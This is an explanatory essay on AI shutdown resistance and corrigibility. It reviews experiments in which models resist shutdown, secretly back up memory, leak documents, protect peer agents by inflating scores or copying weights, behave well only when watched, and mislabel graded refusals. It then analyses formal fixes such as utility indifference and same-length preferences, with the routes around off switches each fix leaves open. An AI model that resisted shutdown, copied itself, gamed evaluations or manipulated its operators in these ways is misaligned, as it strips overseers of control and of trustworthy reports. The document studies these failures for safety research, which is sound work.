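Another result gives reason to distrust the low score. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that when researchers suppressed the internal activity by which Sonnet 4.5 represents that it is being tested, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognizing the test rather than on a general rule.

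In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then drew less on its safety training and more on how AI characters behave in fiction. They wrote stories about well-behaved AIs and trained a model on these and on documents about the constitution. This lowered the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

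One transcript shows what reasoning from a general rule can look like. A model trained on the advice data learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to have it decommissioned. The model rejects blackmail, then considers telling the company's leaders about the affair, which might delay the decision without any threat. It rejects this too, because the affair has no legitimate bearing on the decision, and decides to comply. An aversion only to blackmail would not have ruled out the second plan. Kutasov and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this well.

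Li and colleagues also found that giving reasons helps. They had models read documents about a written specification of good behaviour, then trained them on simple conversations consistent with it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, finds evidence that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on the conversations alone, with written reasoning included, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent.

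The specification stated the general principle about self-preservation and explained it, including how fear of termination can distort judgement. The models had to apply that principle to a new situation, whereas Armstrong's robot would have to discover it from examples.

Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another split them into many subrules, and a third explained the values behind them at about the same length as the subrules. The subrules and the explanations both reduced misaligned behaviour and "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful.

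| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

A longer list therefore helped, but giving reasons did more to prevent this kind of evasion. The advantage of teaching the specification first may also shrink with enough data. With the largest sets of conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 scored close to zero even without training on the documents, so the test was too easy to show a difference between the methods.

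### Telling a model to allow shutdown

People can tell a model to let them shut it down instead of training it on cases. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested this on 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model was given a series of maths problems and told partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

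How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. Thorstad summarizes the rates for the most capable models. With no instruction to allow shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction in the user's message to allow it reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when also told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and in 2 per cent when told that shutdown came before literally everything else.

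Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. The highest rate of disobedience to an explicit instruction was 97 per cent. A user who had tried only one model or one position for the instruction could easily have misjudged how well it worked.

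In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the causes in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight to the step that would shut it down.

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
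| In advance, to comply if a shutdown warning came | 84% |
| In advance, that shutdown outranked every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The model passed only 7 per cent of runs in the top row, partly because looking around before complying counted as a failure, as did trying to hand in its answers early. In some runs, though, it tried to disable the shutdown, even after being told in advance to comply. In its written reasoning, it talked about finishing the maths or saving its progress, and it often wondered whether the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle.

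OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the clearest instructions, with 500 runs in each condition. No failures in 1,000 runs means, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate in that environment is below about 0.3 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they found the wording used by Schlatter's team less effective.

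The investigators conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. A reader replied that this misses the point, because a model that disables its shutdown switch to finish its maths is already following the reasoning that worries people, and each instruction blocks only one result of that reasoning. Telling the model to allow shutdown wouldn't stop it from reporting its user to the government, for instance. One of the investigators answered that the experiment showed only narrow reasoning about the task and was no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation, though it didn't rule one out.

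For the nearest unblocked strategy problem, a model's motive matters less than which actions the instruction covers. These experiments mostly changed the priority of shutdown over the task, so they test how much weight models give a rule more than how broadly they apply it. An instruction that puts shutdown above everything else is already general, and the models followed it in a setting where the right action was clear. Maths problems give a model little opportunity to mislead an operator or persuade her not to shut it down, so the results don't show whether the models would have recognized those actions as breaking the same rule. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

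### When another system faces shutdown

A model that learns a rule about its own off switch may not apply it to another AI's. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter and colleagues, describes tests in which a model has to evaluate another AI agent, or manage files on the server where that agent is stored. The other agent will be shut down if it scores badly in the first case, or lost if the model follows its file instructions in the second. The model knows that the two have worked together, but nobody asks it to protect the other agent, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt didn't mention the idea.

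In tests, all eight models protected the other agent in some way. They inflated its scores, changed settings to disable its shutdown, copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server, or behaved properly only when they thought someone was watching. They did this more for agents that had cooperated, at rates of up to 99 per cent. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when another agent was present.

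*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) reports a replication with five of the models. The main pattern held in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who might lose their job. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The behaviour may therefore come from a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which models could have learned from human writing or from training to be kind. If so, the models generalized in a way that works against the operator.

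The researchers also followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through its later training. They added up the rates for four kinds of protective behaviour, averaged over cooperative, neutral and uncooperative peers.

| Behaviour | After the first stage measured | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the other agent's weights | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Behaving properly only when watched | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Misleading evaluations and tampering with shutdown, together | 6.5 | 7.3 |
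| Total | 16.3 | 15.1 |

An evaluator who measured only weight copying would have seen a fall of more than two-thirds, even though the total across all forms of the behaviour barely changed. The researchers suggest that training shifted the behaviour between forms.

These results don't clearly show a nearest unblocked strategy, because each kind of behaviour had its own test scenarios. The finished model copied fewer weights in the file-management tests and behaved inconsistently more often in a test of whether it noticed supervision. It didn't switch from one method to another in the same situation. Nobody had trained it specifically against copying weights either, so the two changes may have separate causes.

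### Whether closing one route sends a model to another

Some sequences in the summer 2026 case studies by Lynch and colleagues look much more like Yudkowsky's story about heroin. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a standing instruction to comply gracefully if its operator orders a shutdown. When the operator orders one, the model first saves its memory in a public place and asks readers to make copies. When the operator tells it to take this backup down, it removes the visible request and secretly saves its memory somewhere else. The instruction to comply covers shutdown and the next one covers the public backup, but neither mentions a private backup.

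In another simulation, unrelated to shutdown, Claude Opus 4.5 works at a fictional version of Anthropic and finds evidence that a safety result the company is about to publish is misleading. It complains to its managers, who tell it to drop the matter. After the product launch, it tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the email, and it can't post in a channel that researchers at other companies read. It then gives the evidence to a nervous junior employee and helps her word a post for that channel. Nobody in the simulation had suggested going outside the company.

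Lynch and colleagues found these cases by looking for failures and adjusting the scenarios until interesting ones appeared. They warn that the rates depend on which models they used in that search. In the simulation of the misleading safety result, direct leaks were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 3 of 20 runs, six other models in 1 of 20 each, and six in none. A transcript also can't show that a blocked route caused the next attempt. Showing that would require running the same scenario many times with the route open and many times with it closed.

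One experiment by Lynch and colleagues compares models' behaviour before and after a loophole is closed, though it concerns grading. Developers often use language models to label the behaviour of other models. Lynch and colleagues showed several Claude models transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The graders had to label whether that model had followed the operator's instructions, so the right label was always "non-compliant". But Lynch and colleagues also told the graders in the prompt that developers would use this label to train such refusals away.

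Many of the graders labeled the refusals compliant, in some cases on the grounds that refusing complied with a higher rule. Lynch and colleagues then tightened the definition so that any refusal counted as non-compliant, however ethical its reasons. They made 90 calls to each grader under each definition.

| Grader and definition | Wrong label | No usable label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, original | 77 | 10 or fewer | 3 to 13 |
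| Claude Mythos Preview, tightened | 6 | 68 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, original | 67 | 10 or fewer | 13 to 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, tightened | 6 | 1 | 83 |

The same patch affected the two models differently. Mythos Preview gave 71 fewer wrong labels, but at least 58 of the 90 calls changed to having no usable label, mostly because the model declined to give one. Opus 4.8 nearly always gave the right label instead. Both changes are improvements, since Anthropic permits a model to refuse openly, and a missing label is easier to notice than a false one. But a developer who counted only wrong labels would have thought the patch had the same effect on both models.

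A few calls produced a new loophole. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that the "genuine operator" was Anthropic and that the refusal was compliant because it had followed Anthropic's guidelines. The new definition specified what counted as compliance but not whom the model had to comply with.

Other evidence shows that closing some routes to cheating can reduce the total amount of cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks that involve tools. When the researchers secured the test environment, for example by restricting access to files, cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of runs across all models and tasks. The success rate hardly changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. If the agents had switched to other tricks that the benchmark could detect, the cheating rate would have stayed near 6.5 per cent. However, these agents had a good alternative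 to cheating, because they could usually do the task honestly. The researchers also removed opportunities to cheat instead of adding rules for the agents to interpret.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues with simulated institutions had the opposite result. Their model saw every earlier patch as it wrote each new plan, so it could have inferred the rule "don't exploit loopholes", as Armstrong hoped an AI would do from such examples. But training gave the highest rewards to plans that beat the best score so far, including plans that exploited a new loophole. In the 32 environments based on real regulations, the trained model found strategies matching 61 per cent of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. The same model with the same growing list of patches, but without the training, found 43 per cent. So examples of forbidden behaviour are not enough to teach a general rule if training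 continues to reward breaking it.

No known published experiment has closed one route around an off switch and measured whether a model then uses the others more. Such an experiment could be fairly simple. Suppose a model disables its switch in 40 per cent of runs, copies itself in 10, misleads the operator in 5 and does not resist shutdown in 45. Researchers train it until it never disables the switch, then repeat the scenario. If it now copies itself in 25 per cent of runs and misleads the operator in 10, then 20 of the 40 percentage points have moved to other routes. Total resistance has fallen from 55 to 35 per cent, but an operator who watched only the switch would report that the training had eliminated the problem.

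The researchers could train a second copy of the model with an explanation of why people need to be able to stop it, then compare how often the two copies use the untrained routes around shutdown. They would have to keep those routes out of both sets of training data, and they would need far more than 20 runs to measure changes of a few percentage points. They would also have to account for models that recognize a test, since a model that avoids every route because it suspects a test has not necessarily learned the general rule. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation.

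## Changing the incentive instead of blocking routes

A patch makes one route less attractive but leaves the agent with a reason to look for another. Designers could instead try to remove that reason by making sure the agent gains nothing from avoiding shutdown. They would then not have to know what the routes are.

In the worked example with four routes, the agent valued its finished task at 100 and being shut down at 0. Suppose its designers now give it 100 for being shut down as well, and nothing extra for work that a copy does after a shutdown. Each route still subtracts the same amount from the agent's total as before.

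| Option | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 100 |
| Talk the operator round | 1 | 99 |
| Disable the switch | 2 | 98 |
| Slow the switch down | 2 | 98 |
| Have a helper program block the signal | 3 | 97 |
| Make a copy | 5 | 95 |

The agent gets 100 whether or not anyone stops it, so taking any route around shutdown lowers its score by exactly what it gives up to take that route. Slowing the switch down, which the operator had overlooked, now scores less than leaving the switch alone, although no rule mentions it. The same is true of any other unlisted route, provided the agent gives up something to take it and the route changes nothing else except the chance of shutdown.

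### Paying the right amount

The condition about copies matters because if the copy's 90 points still counted after a shutdown, they would be added to the 100, and making a copy would score 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 190 − 5 = 131. To prevent this, the designers have to specify which later work counts as the copy's, including in unclear cases, such as when the agent leaves behind a script that isn't quite a copy or passes its notes to another AI system.

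The reward for shutdown also has to be the right size. If a shutdown is worth 90, leaving the switch alone scores 96, so the agent goes back to disabling it, which scores 98. If a shutdown is worth 110, leaving the switch alone scores 104, and the agent would give up almost 6 points to guarantee a shutdown.

The theorem by Soares and colleagues about a payment that is too low has a counterpart for one that is too high, but they add that a rough match may be enough if manipulation itself lowers the agent's score by a lot. With a payment of 97, every route in the table still scores lower than leaving the switch alone, which scores 98.8. But an unlisted route that removed the whole risk and lost only 1 point would score 99.

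A payment fixed in advance is also unlikely to stay right. If the agent discovers that its task is worth 150, not 100, leaving the switch alone scores 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 = 130, while disabling it scores 148.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's answer was to have the agent calculate the payment itself, a technique called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues analyse a version for their agent that acts once before a possible press and once after. It works as follows:

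1. The agent has a normal utility function, *U<sub>N</sub>*, for its task, and a shutdown utility function, *U<sub>S</sub>*, which is high if it shuts down properly and low if it doesn't.
2. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is *U<sub>N</sub>*.
3. If somebody presses it, the score is *U<sub>S</sub>* + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the agent's first action and *f*(*a*) is a correcting term.
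4. The correcting term is what the agent expects from *U<sub>N</sub>* if it does *a* and nobody presses, minus what it expects from *U<sub>S</sub>* if it does *a* and somebody does.

The added part makes up for the work the agent loses when the shutdown button is pressed, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The subtracted part cancels what the agent would gain by shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either.

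For example, an agent that works normally might expect a utility of 100 if the button isn't pressed and 10 from *U<sub>S</sub>* if it is. The correcting term is then 90, so both cases are worth 100. If the agent gives up 2 points to disable the button, it expects only 98 without a press, and the correcting term changes so that the other case is also worth 98. The chance of a press doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, so the agent won't sacrifice any utility to change that chance.

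The agent still shuts down when asked. By the time somebody presses the button, it has already taken its first action and the correcting term is fixed, so the agent can improve its score only by doing what *U<sub>S</sub>* rewards.

### What indifference leaves open

An agent that doesn't care whether people press its button may not care whether the button works. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can write software that stops the machines on a shutdown command, or slightly more convenient software that ignores the command. Suppose these are the values:

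| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't stop |
|---|---|---|
| *U<sub>N</sub>* if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| *U<sub>S</sub>* if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correcting term | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses machines that don't stop, to gain a single point. *U<sub>S</sub>* gives them a disastrously low score, but the correcting term fully offsets it. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the convenience and however large the disaster. The same reasoning applies to any subagent (a system the agent builds to work for it) and to the agent's own shutdown code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, because the sign rewards the agent for making its own shutdown go badly.

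The correcting term can also reward the agent for causing a button press after a bad outcome. Suppose the agent is about to see a coin toss, and its normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press would be 10, and the correcting term would give it the same 10 after a press. Building the arm therefore raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

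Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". It could be serious outside the toy example. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that the programmers stop it. If its programmers tend to stop it after news it considers very good, it has a reason to change that tendency.

Utility indifference therefore removes the incentive behind a class of routes, including routes nobody listed. It does not cover routes that change what pressing the switch does or which events coincide with a press. The agent may defeat its switch as a side effect of choosing the cheaper software, without searching for a way to do so.

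### Causal indifference

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares this method with Jessica Taylor's later method, causal indifference. Under causal indifference, the agent considers two hypothetical worlds, one where an outside intervention sets the instruction to "carry on" and one where it sets the instruction to "shut down", regardless of what the agent did earlier. The agent chooses the plan with the highest sum of its normal score in the first world and its shutdown score in the second.

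The agent treats the instruction as beyond its influence, so it has no reason to try to change it, but it has to prepare for both possible instructions. On the building site, machines that stop score 99 + 10 = 109, and machines that don't score 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the agent now builds machines that stop. It also has no use for the mechanical arm, because in the world where nobody presses the button, the coin is as likely to land tails with the arm as without it.

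This fixes the problem with subagents only if the shutdown score counts them. In Carey and Everitt's model, a single variable records whether the system and all its subagents have shut down, but designers have to define that variable for a real system. Carey and Everitt note that this is hard for an AI that runs an electricity network, where an abrupt stop is dangerous, or one that has handed its work to other agents. The designers also have to decide how much weight the agent should give to keeping shutdown working. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its ability to shut down no matter what might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it still could.

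Arbital raises another doubt, that an agent imagining the press as an outside intervention ignores real connections between the press and everything else. For example, a real press usually means that something has gone wrong, but the agent would not infer this from the imagined press.

Neither form of indifference prevents manipulation that the task itself rewards. Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. Flattery might make people less willing to switch it off, but it might also keep them talking, which raises the chatbot's score even if we hold their decision about the switch fixed. In effect, this route around shutdown adds to the score instead of reducing it. If persuading the operator also improved the agent's work by 3 points, that route would score 102 in the table at the start of this section, and the agent would choose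 it.

Carey and Everitt give a formal example in which both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate a person, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. The person's expected utility is −1/4, where 0 is neutral. Their proofs that indifference is safe therefore assume that the person remains "vigilant", meaning that they ask for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. Causal indifference fixes the main fault of the older method, but its safety depends on how the agent's ordinary work affects people's judgement, an effect the designers may not have specified at all.

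### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) proposes a different way to repair utility indifference and tests it in a simulated car factory. An agent runs the factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After six steps, people press a button that makes each new petrol car worth −2. The agent can also build one fewer car and use the effort to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

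Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. When one act of lobbying could delay the press by two steps, the agent alternated between building and lobbying, so the press never came. Holtman first tried adjusting the rewards by hand. In one setting, the agent stopped lobbying when an electric car was worth exactly 2 points after the press. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 points for an earlier one.

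When the button is pressed, Holtman's correcting term gives the agent the reward it would have gone on to receive under the old reward function, minus what it can receive under the new one. With this term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

Holtman attributes part of the earlier failure to the model used by Soares and colleagues, which places the agent's utility function outside the world. Nothing can alter the function there, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman's model makes the reward function part of the world, which gives the agent a reason to protect it, including the part that governs its behaviour after the shutdown button is pressed.

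The agent still neglected equipment that it would need only after the button press. In one run, the agent could have prevented the loss of electric car production at step 10 by giving up one car. It did not, because before the press it made decisions as if the press would never come. In another run, it interrupted production just before the press to improve the petrol line, and never used the improvement.

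So Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for any situation where an agent with the post-press goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The agent then gave up the one car to protect the equipment. When it built a second assembly line under a subagent's control, it also chose a subagent that would obey a stop signal.

However, the penalty covers only finished cars, because that is what the post-press goal measures. A subagent that builds petrol engines doesn't change the finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make it stoppable. Holtman considers penalizing every unstoppable subagent, but that would require definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. The proof of safety relies instead on the assumption that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents because their own plans may change.

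This is an indirect form of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The penalty is itself a patch for a described class of bad outcomes, and the engine builder falls outside that description. The difference is that the agent has no particular reason to prefer an unstoppable engine builder, though it will build one if that happens to be easier.

Holtman says the correction also fails if disabling the button increases production. When disabling it lowered that step's car production by 1 per cent, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and when production rose by 1 per cent, the agent either disabled the button or pressed it. Designers therefore have to ensure that interfering with the button would lower production. Holtman suggests making the agent run only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key. To disable this switch,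 the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from a guarded building.

Outsiders could also change the agent's incentives. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correcting term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raises the number of cars needed to about 5,000. But if the penalty is very large, anyone could extort a couple of cars from the agent by threatening to change the function, even if the threat is not very credible.

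### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley instead gives up completeness, the assumption in his Third Theorem that an agent with no preference between two prospects regards them as exactly equal.

Completeness makes it hard for an agent to be neutral about shutdown. Suppose the record-copying agent considers a short run with 1,000 records and a long run with 3,000 exactly equally good. One more record in the long run would give it a reason to avoid shutdown, and one more in the short run would give it a reason to seek shutdown. Because such a small change is enough to end its neutrality, an agent with complete preferences will almost always favour one or the other.

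Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation up to its shutdown. Such an agent prefers a long run with 3,001 records to a long run with 3,000, but has no preference between either of them and the short run, however many records we add. We can't represent these preferences by giving each run a single utility, because the short run's utility would have to equal those of both long runs, which differ from each other. But the preferences aren't incoherent. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

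In Thornley's usage, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. He argues that this doesn't mean the agent will resist shutdown at random. Outside training, no action settles exactly when a shutdown will come, so every option leaves some chance of shutdown at every time. The agent could only make some times more likely, and he argues that a competent agent won't give up anything to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If you don't mind which flavour a spinning wheel gives you, you won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias the wheel.

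For example, suppose the operator will stop the agent either at noon or at six, and disabling her noon command would take the agent as long as copying 100 records.

| Option | Chance of a noon stop | Records if stopped at noon | Records if stopped at six | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Disable the noon command | 10% | 900 | 2,900 | 2,700 |

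An agent that maximizes expected records disables the command. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each possible stopping time. Leaving the switch alone yields 100 more records whether the stop comes at noon or at six, so the agent leaves it alone. For the same reason, it rejects any route whose only benefit is to delay the stop and that yields fewer records at each stopping time, whether or not the designers have thought of that route.

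Some routes to delaying shutdown also serve the agent's other goals. For example, an agent might build a factory on top of its off switch because that is the best place for a factory. Thornley recommends several independent switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by accident.

His agents can also manage the news. Suppose an agent has earned $2 for its user and is waiting for a coin toss. After a bad result, it will earn nothing more, but nobody will stop it early. After a good result, it could earn another $3, but there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will stop it first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that would cut this chance to 20 per cent. If the agent isn't stopped early, its expected earnings are $2.50 without the robot and about $3.33 with it. If it is stopped early, it earns $2 with or without the robot. So it will build the robot if the robot is free.

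Thornley replies that building such a robot will cost something, and shows that the agent would not pay $1 for it. But in the fuller version of his proposal, the agent adds up its expected results for the different lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. If both lengths count equally, it would build the robot at any price below about 42 cents. Thornley expects that people would notice the cheapest robots and shut the agent down.

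The agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns $1 now and carries a 1 per cent chance of an early shutdown, while theft earns $2 now and carries a 99 per cent chance. If nobody stops the agent early, it earns a further $100. Honest work has an expected value of $100 and theft of $3, but theft earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early, so the agent steals. Thornley's remedy is to shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. The agent may then do something else the retraining didn't cover. The proposal therefore still relies on patching, but it is meant to produce an agent that won't resist being patched.

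### Copies, successors and other ways to stop

Thornley argues that an exact copy of the agent has the same preferences, so it won't resist shutdown either. To build a capable successor without those preferences, the agent would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own problem of getting the successor to do what it wants. People could watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

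This is a good answer to the worry that copies will resist shutdown, but it doesn't remove the reason to make them. Formally, a trajectory ends when the agent shuts down, so nothing a copy does later should matter to the agent. A trained agent might still care about what happens after that. Suppose it values the finished task whoever finishes it, as in the worked example, where making a copy loses 5 points and the copy is worth 90 after a shutdown. Making a copy then gives the agent 95 instead of 100 if nobody stops it, and 85 instead of 0 if somebody does. Neither option is better at both trajectory lengths, so the basic condition doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. If the agent adds the two results with equal weight, it gets 180 with a copy and 100 without, so it makes the copy, and the operator has to find and stop both.

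The proposal also depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley defines it as receiving a particular signal, so that a robot still has a reason not to get run over. Being hit by a car doesn't change when the signal arrives, so the robot can compare crossing a busy road with waiting as it would any other options. But if the operator cuts an agent's power without sending the signal, the agent may try to avoid the power cut as it would avoid the car. The designers have to decide in advance which ways of stopping the agent count as shutdown, and it could still have a reason to resist any they leave out.

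### Tests of same-length preferences, and their cost

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this principle in gridworlds, which are simple games on a grid of squares. Thorstad describes the results. The agents move around collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays the end of the game. In training, they earn less if they keep choosing games of the same length. Cullen and colleagues gave each agent two scores:

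- **Neutrality** measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, using a formula for randomness. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split about 0.47.
- **Usefulness** measures how many coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

The agents came close to the best possible result on both, so the training can produce the preferences in a simple setting without making the agents bad at collecting coins. But stepping on the button is a route the designers put there, so high scores don't show whether an agent will leave its switch alone when it finds a route nobody planned. The claim that it will depends on Thornley's further argument about giving something up to change the odds.

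Thorstad objects that these agents give up useful longer runs. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to lengthen the game, while a neutral one chooses the short game half the time. If the longer game offered 1,000 coins and the shorter one offered one, the neutral agent would still split its choices evenly and average about 500 coins, yet it would get the maximum score for usefulness. Thorstad compares its reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off with the money. This ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely.

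Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. How much the lost usefulness matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If the operator wants the agent to run longer, she can choose not to stop it, and the proposal is meant to prevent the agent from extending its own run whenever it sees a benefit. The loss is harder to dismiss when the agent knows something she doesn't, such as that a stop at noon will ruin a nearly finished job. She would want the agent to tell her, but a neutral agent won't if telling her takes any effort and only makes a longer run more likely.

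### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. To make the AI useful, its designers put the off switch out of its reach and promise to switch it off once it has completed some tasks. If the AI becomes able to reach the switch without permission, it shuts itself down.

Giving an AI the goal of being shut down is meant to make its nearest unblocked strategy harmless. For example, designers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break its codes. An AI that can't hack has to work for people to get shut down. If it learns to hack, its best unblocked option is to open the safe and shut itself down, a harmless result. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire. They also point out that an AI with the goal of making 1,000 paperclips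 might keep counting them forever to be slightly more certain it had succeeded, whereas an AI that has shut down can't do anything more.

The main objection is that the agent may manipulate people into stopping it, a danger Soares and colleagues saw in making shutdown too rewarding. Suppose being off is worth 100 points to the AI and doing the agreed work subtracts 30, so that working scores 70. If threatening to damage the database subtracts 5 and persuades the operator nine times out of ten, the threat scores 85 on average, so the AI makes it. If the threat works only half the time, it scores 45 and the AI does its job. The outcome depends on how people respond to threats, which the designers don't control.

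Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious, because people who catch an AI trying to disempower them can let it shut down at once. This should end the immediate danger. But an AI that expects people to give in can easily avoid its work by making threats, and it may have to do some harm first to make the threats believable.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. Useful work is a secondary goal, which it pursues only if it can't shut down. He would keep the AI inside a deliberately weak inner barrier, with an off switch just beyond it, and an outer barrier that is as strong as possible. Every dangerous ability should give the AI a quick way through the inner barrier. For example, designers worried about manipulation could include puzzles about what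 other people are thinking that are easier than manipulating the staff. If they worry about internet access, they could set up a web page that shuts the AI down when the AI visits it.

The designers then need a list of dangerous abilities, with an exit for each. If they overlook one, an AI with that ability may have no harmless way to shut down, and may use the ability on people instead. Conitzer acknowledges that an unanticipated dangerous ability is likely to emerge eventually. The proposal therefore replaces the problem of listing ways to avoid shutdown with the problem of listing abilities that should lead to it.

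The AI might also reach its goal in a harmful way. It could destroy far more than itself, or build other AI systems to keep it shut down. If it regards every copy of itself as part of itself, it has a reason to destroy them all. Training could also teach it to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson note that it would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could press it without shutting down. Conitzer suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down", which rules out some of these plans but not building other AI systems.

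Commercial pressure could also weaken the tripwire. An AI that shuts itself down whenever it becomes capable enough is a poor product, and Conitzer worries that companies would keep strengthening the inner barrier to make the AI return to work. Each time, they would close the harmless exit the AI had just used, and its next-best option might be harmful.

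## What a proof over a small option set establishes

An agent that is trying to serve someone's wishes may also leave its off switch alone because it is unsure what those wishes are. Her decision to switch it off is evidence about what she wants, so the agent has a reason to let her decide. Researchers have proved this in a model where the agent has only three moves, which raises the question of what the proof establishes about an agent with thousands.

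### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative. She knows *U* but can't write it down for the robot, which has only probabilities for it. The robot's goal is to get her as much utility as possible. It moves first and has three choices:

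1. **Act.** It bypasses her oversight, for example by disabling the switch, and goes ahead.
2. **Wait.** It tells her what it would like to do and lets her decide.
3. **Switch itself off.**

| Robot's move | If she presses the switch | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The main theorem assumes a rational human, who presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative. Waiting then yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, and neither of the other moves can do better. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both.

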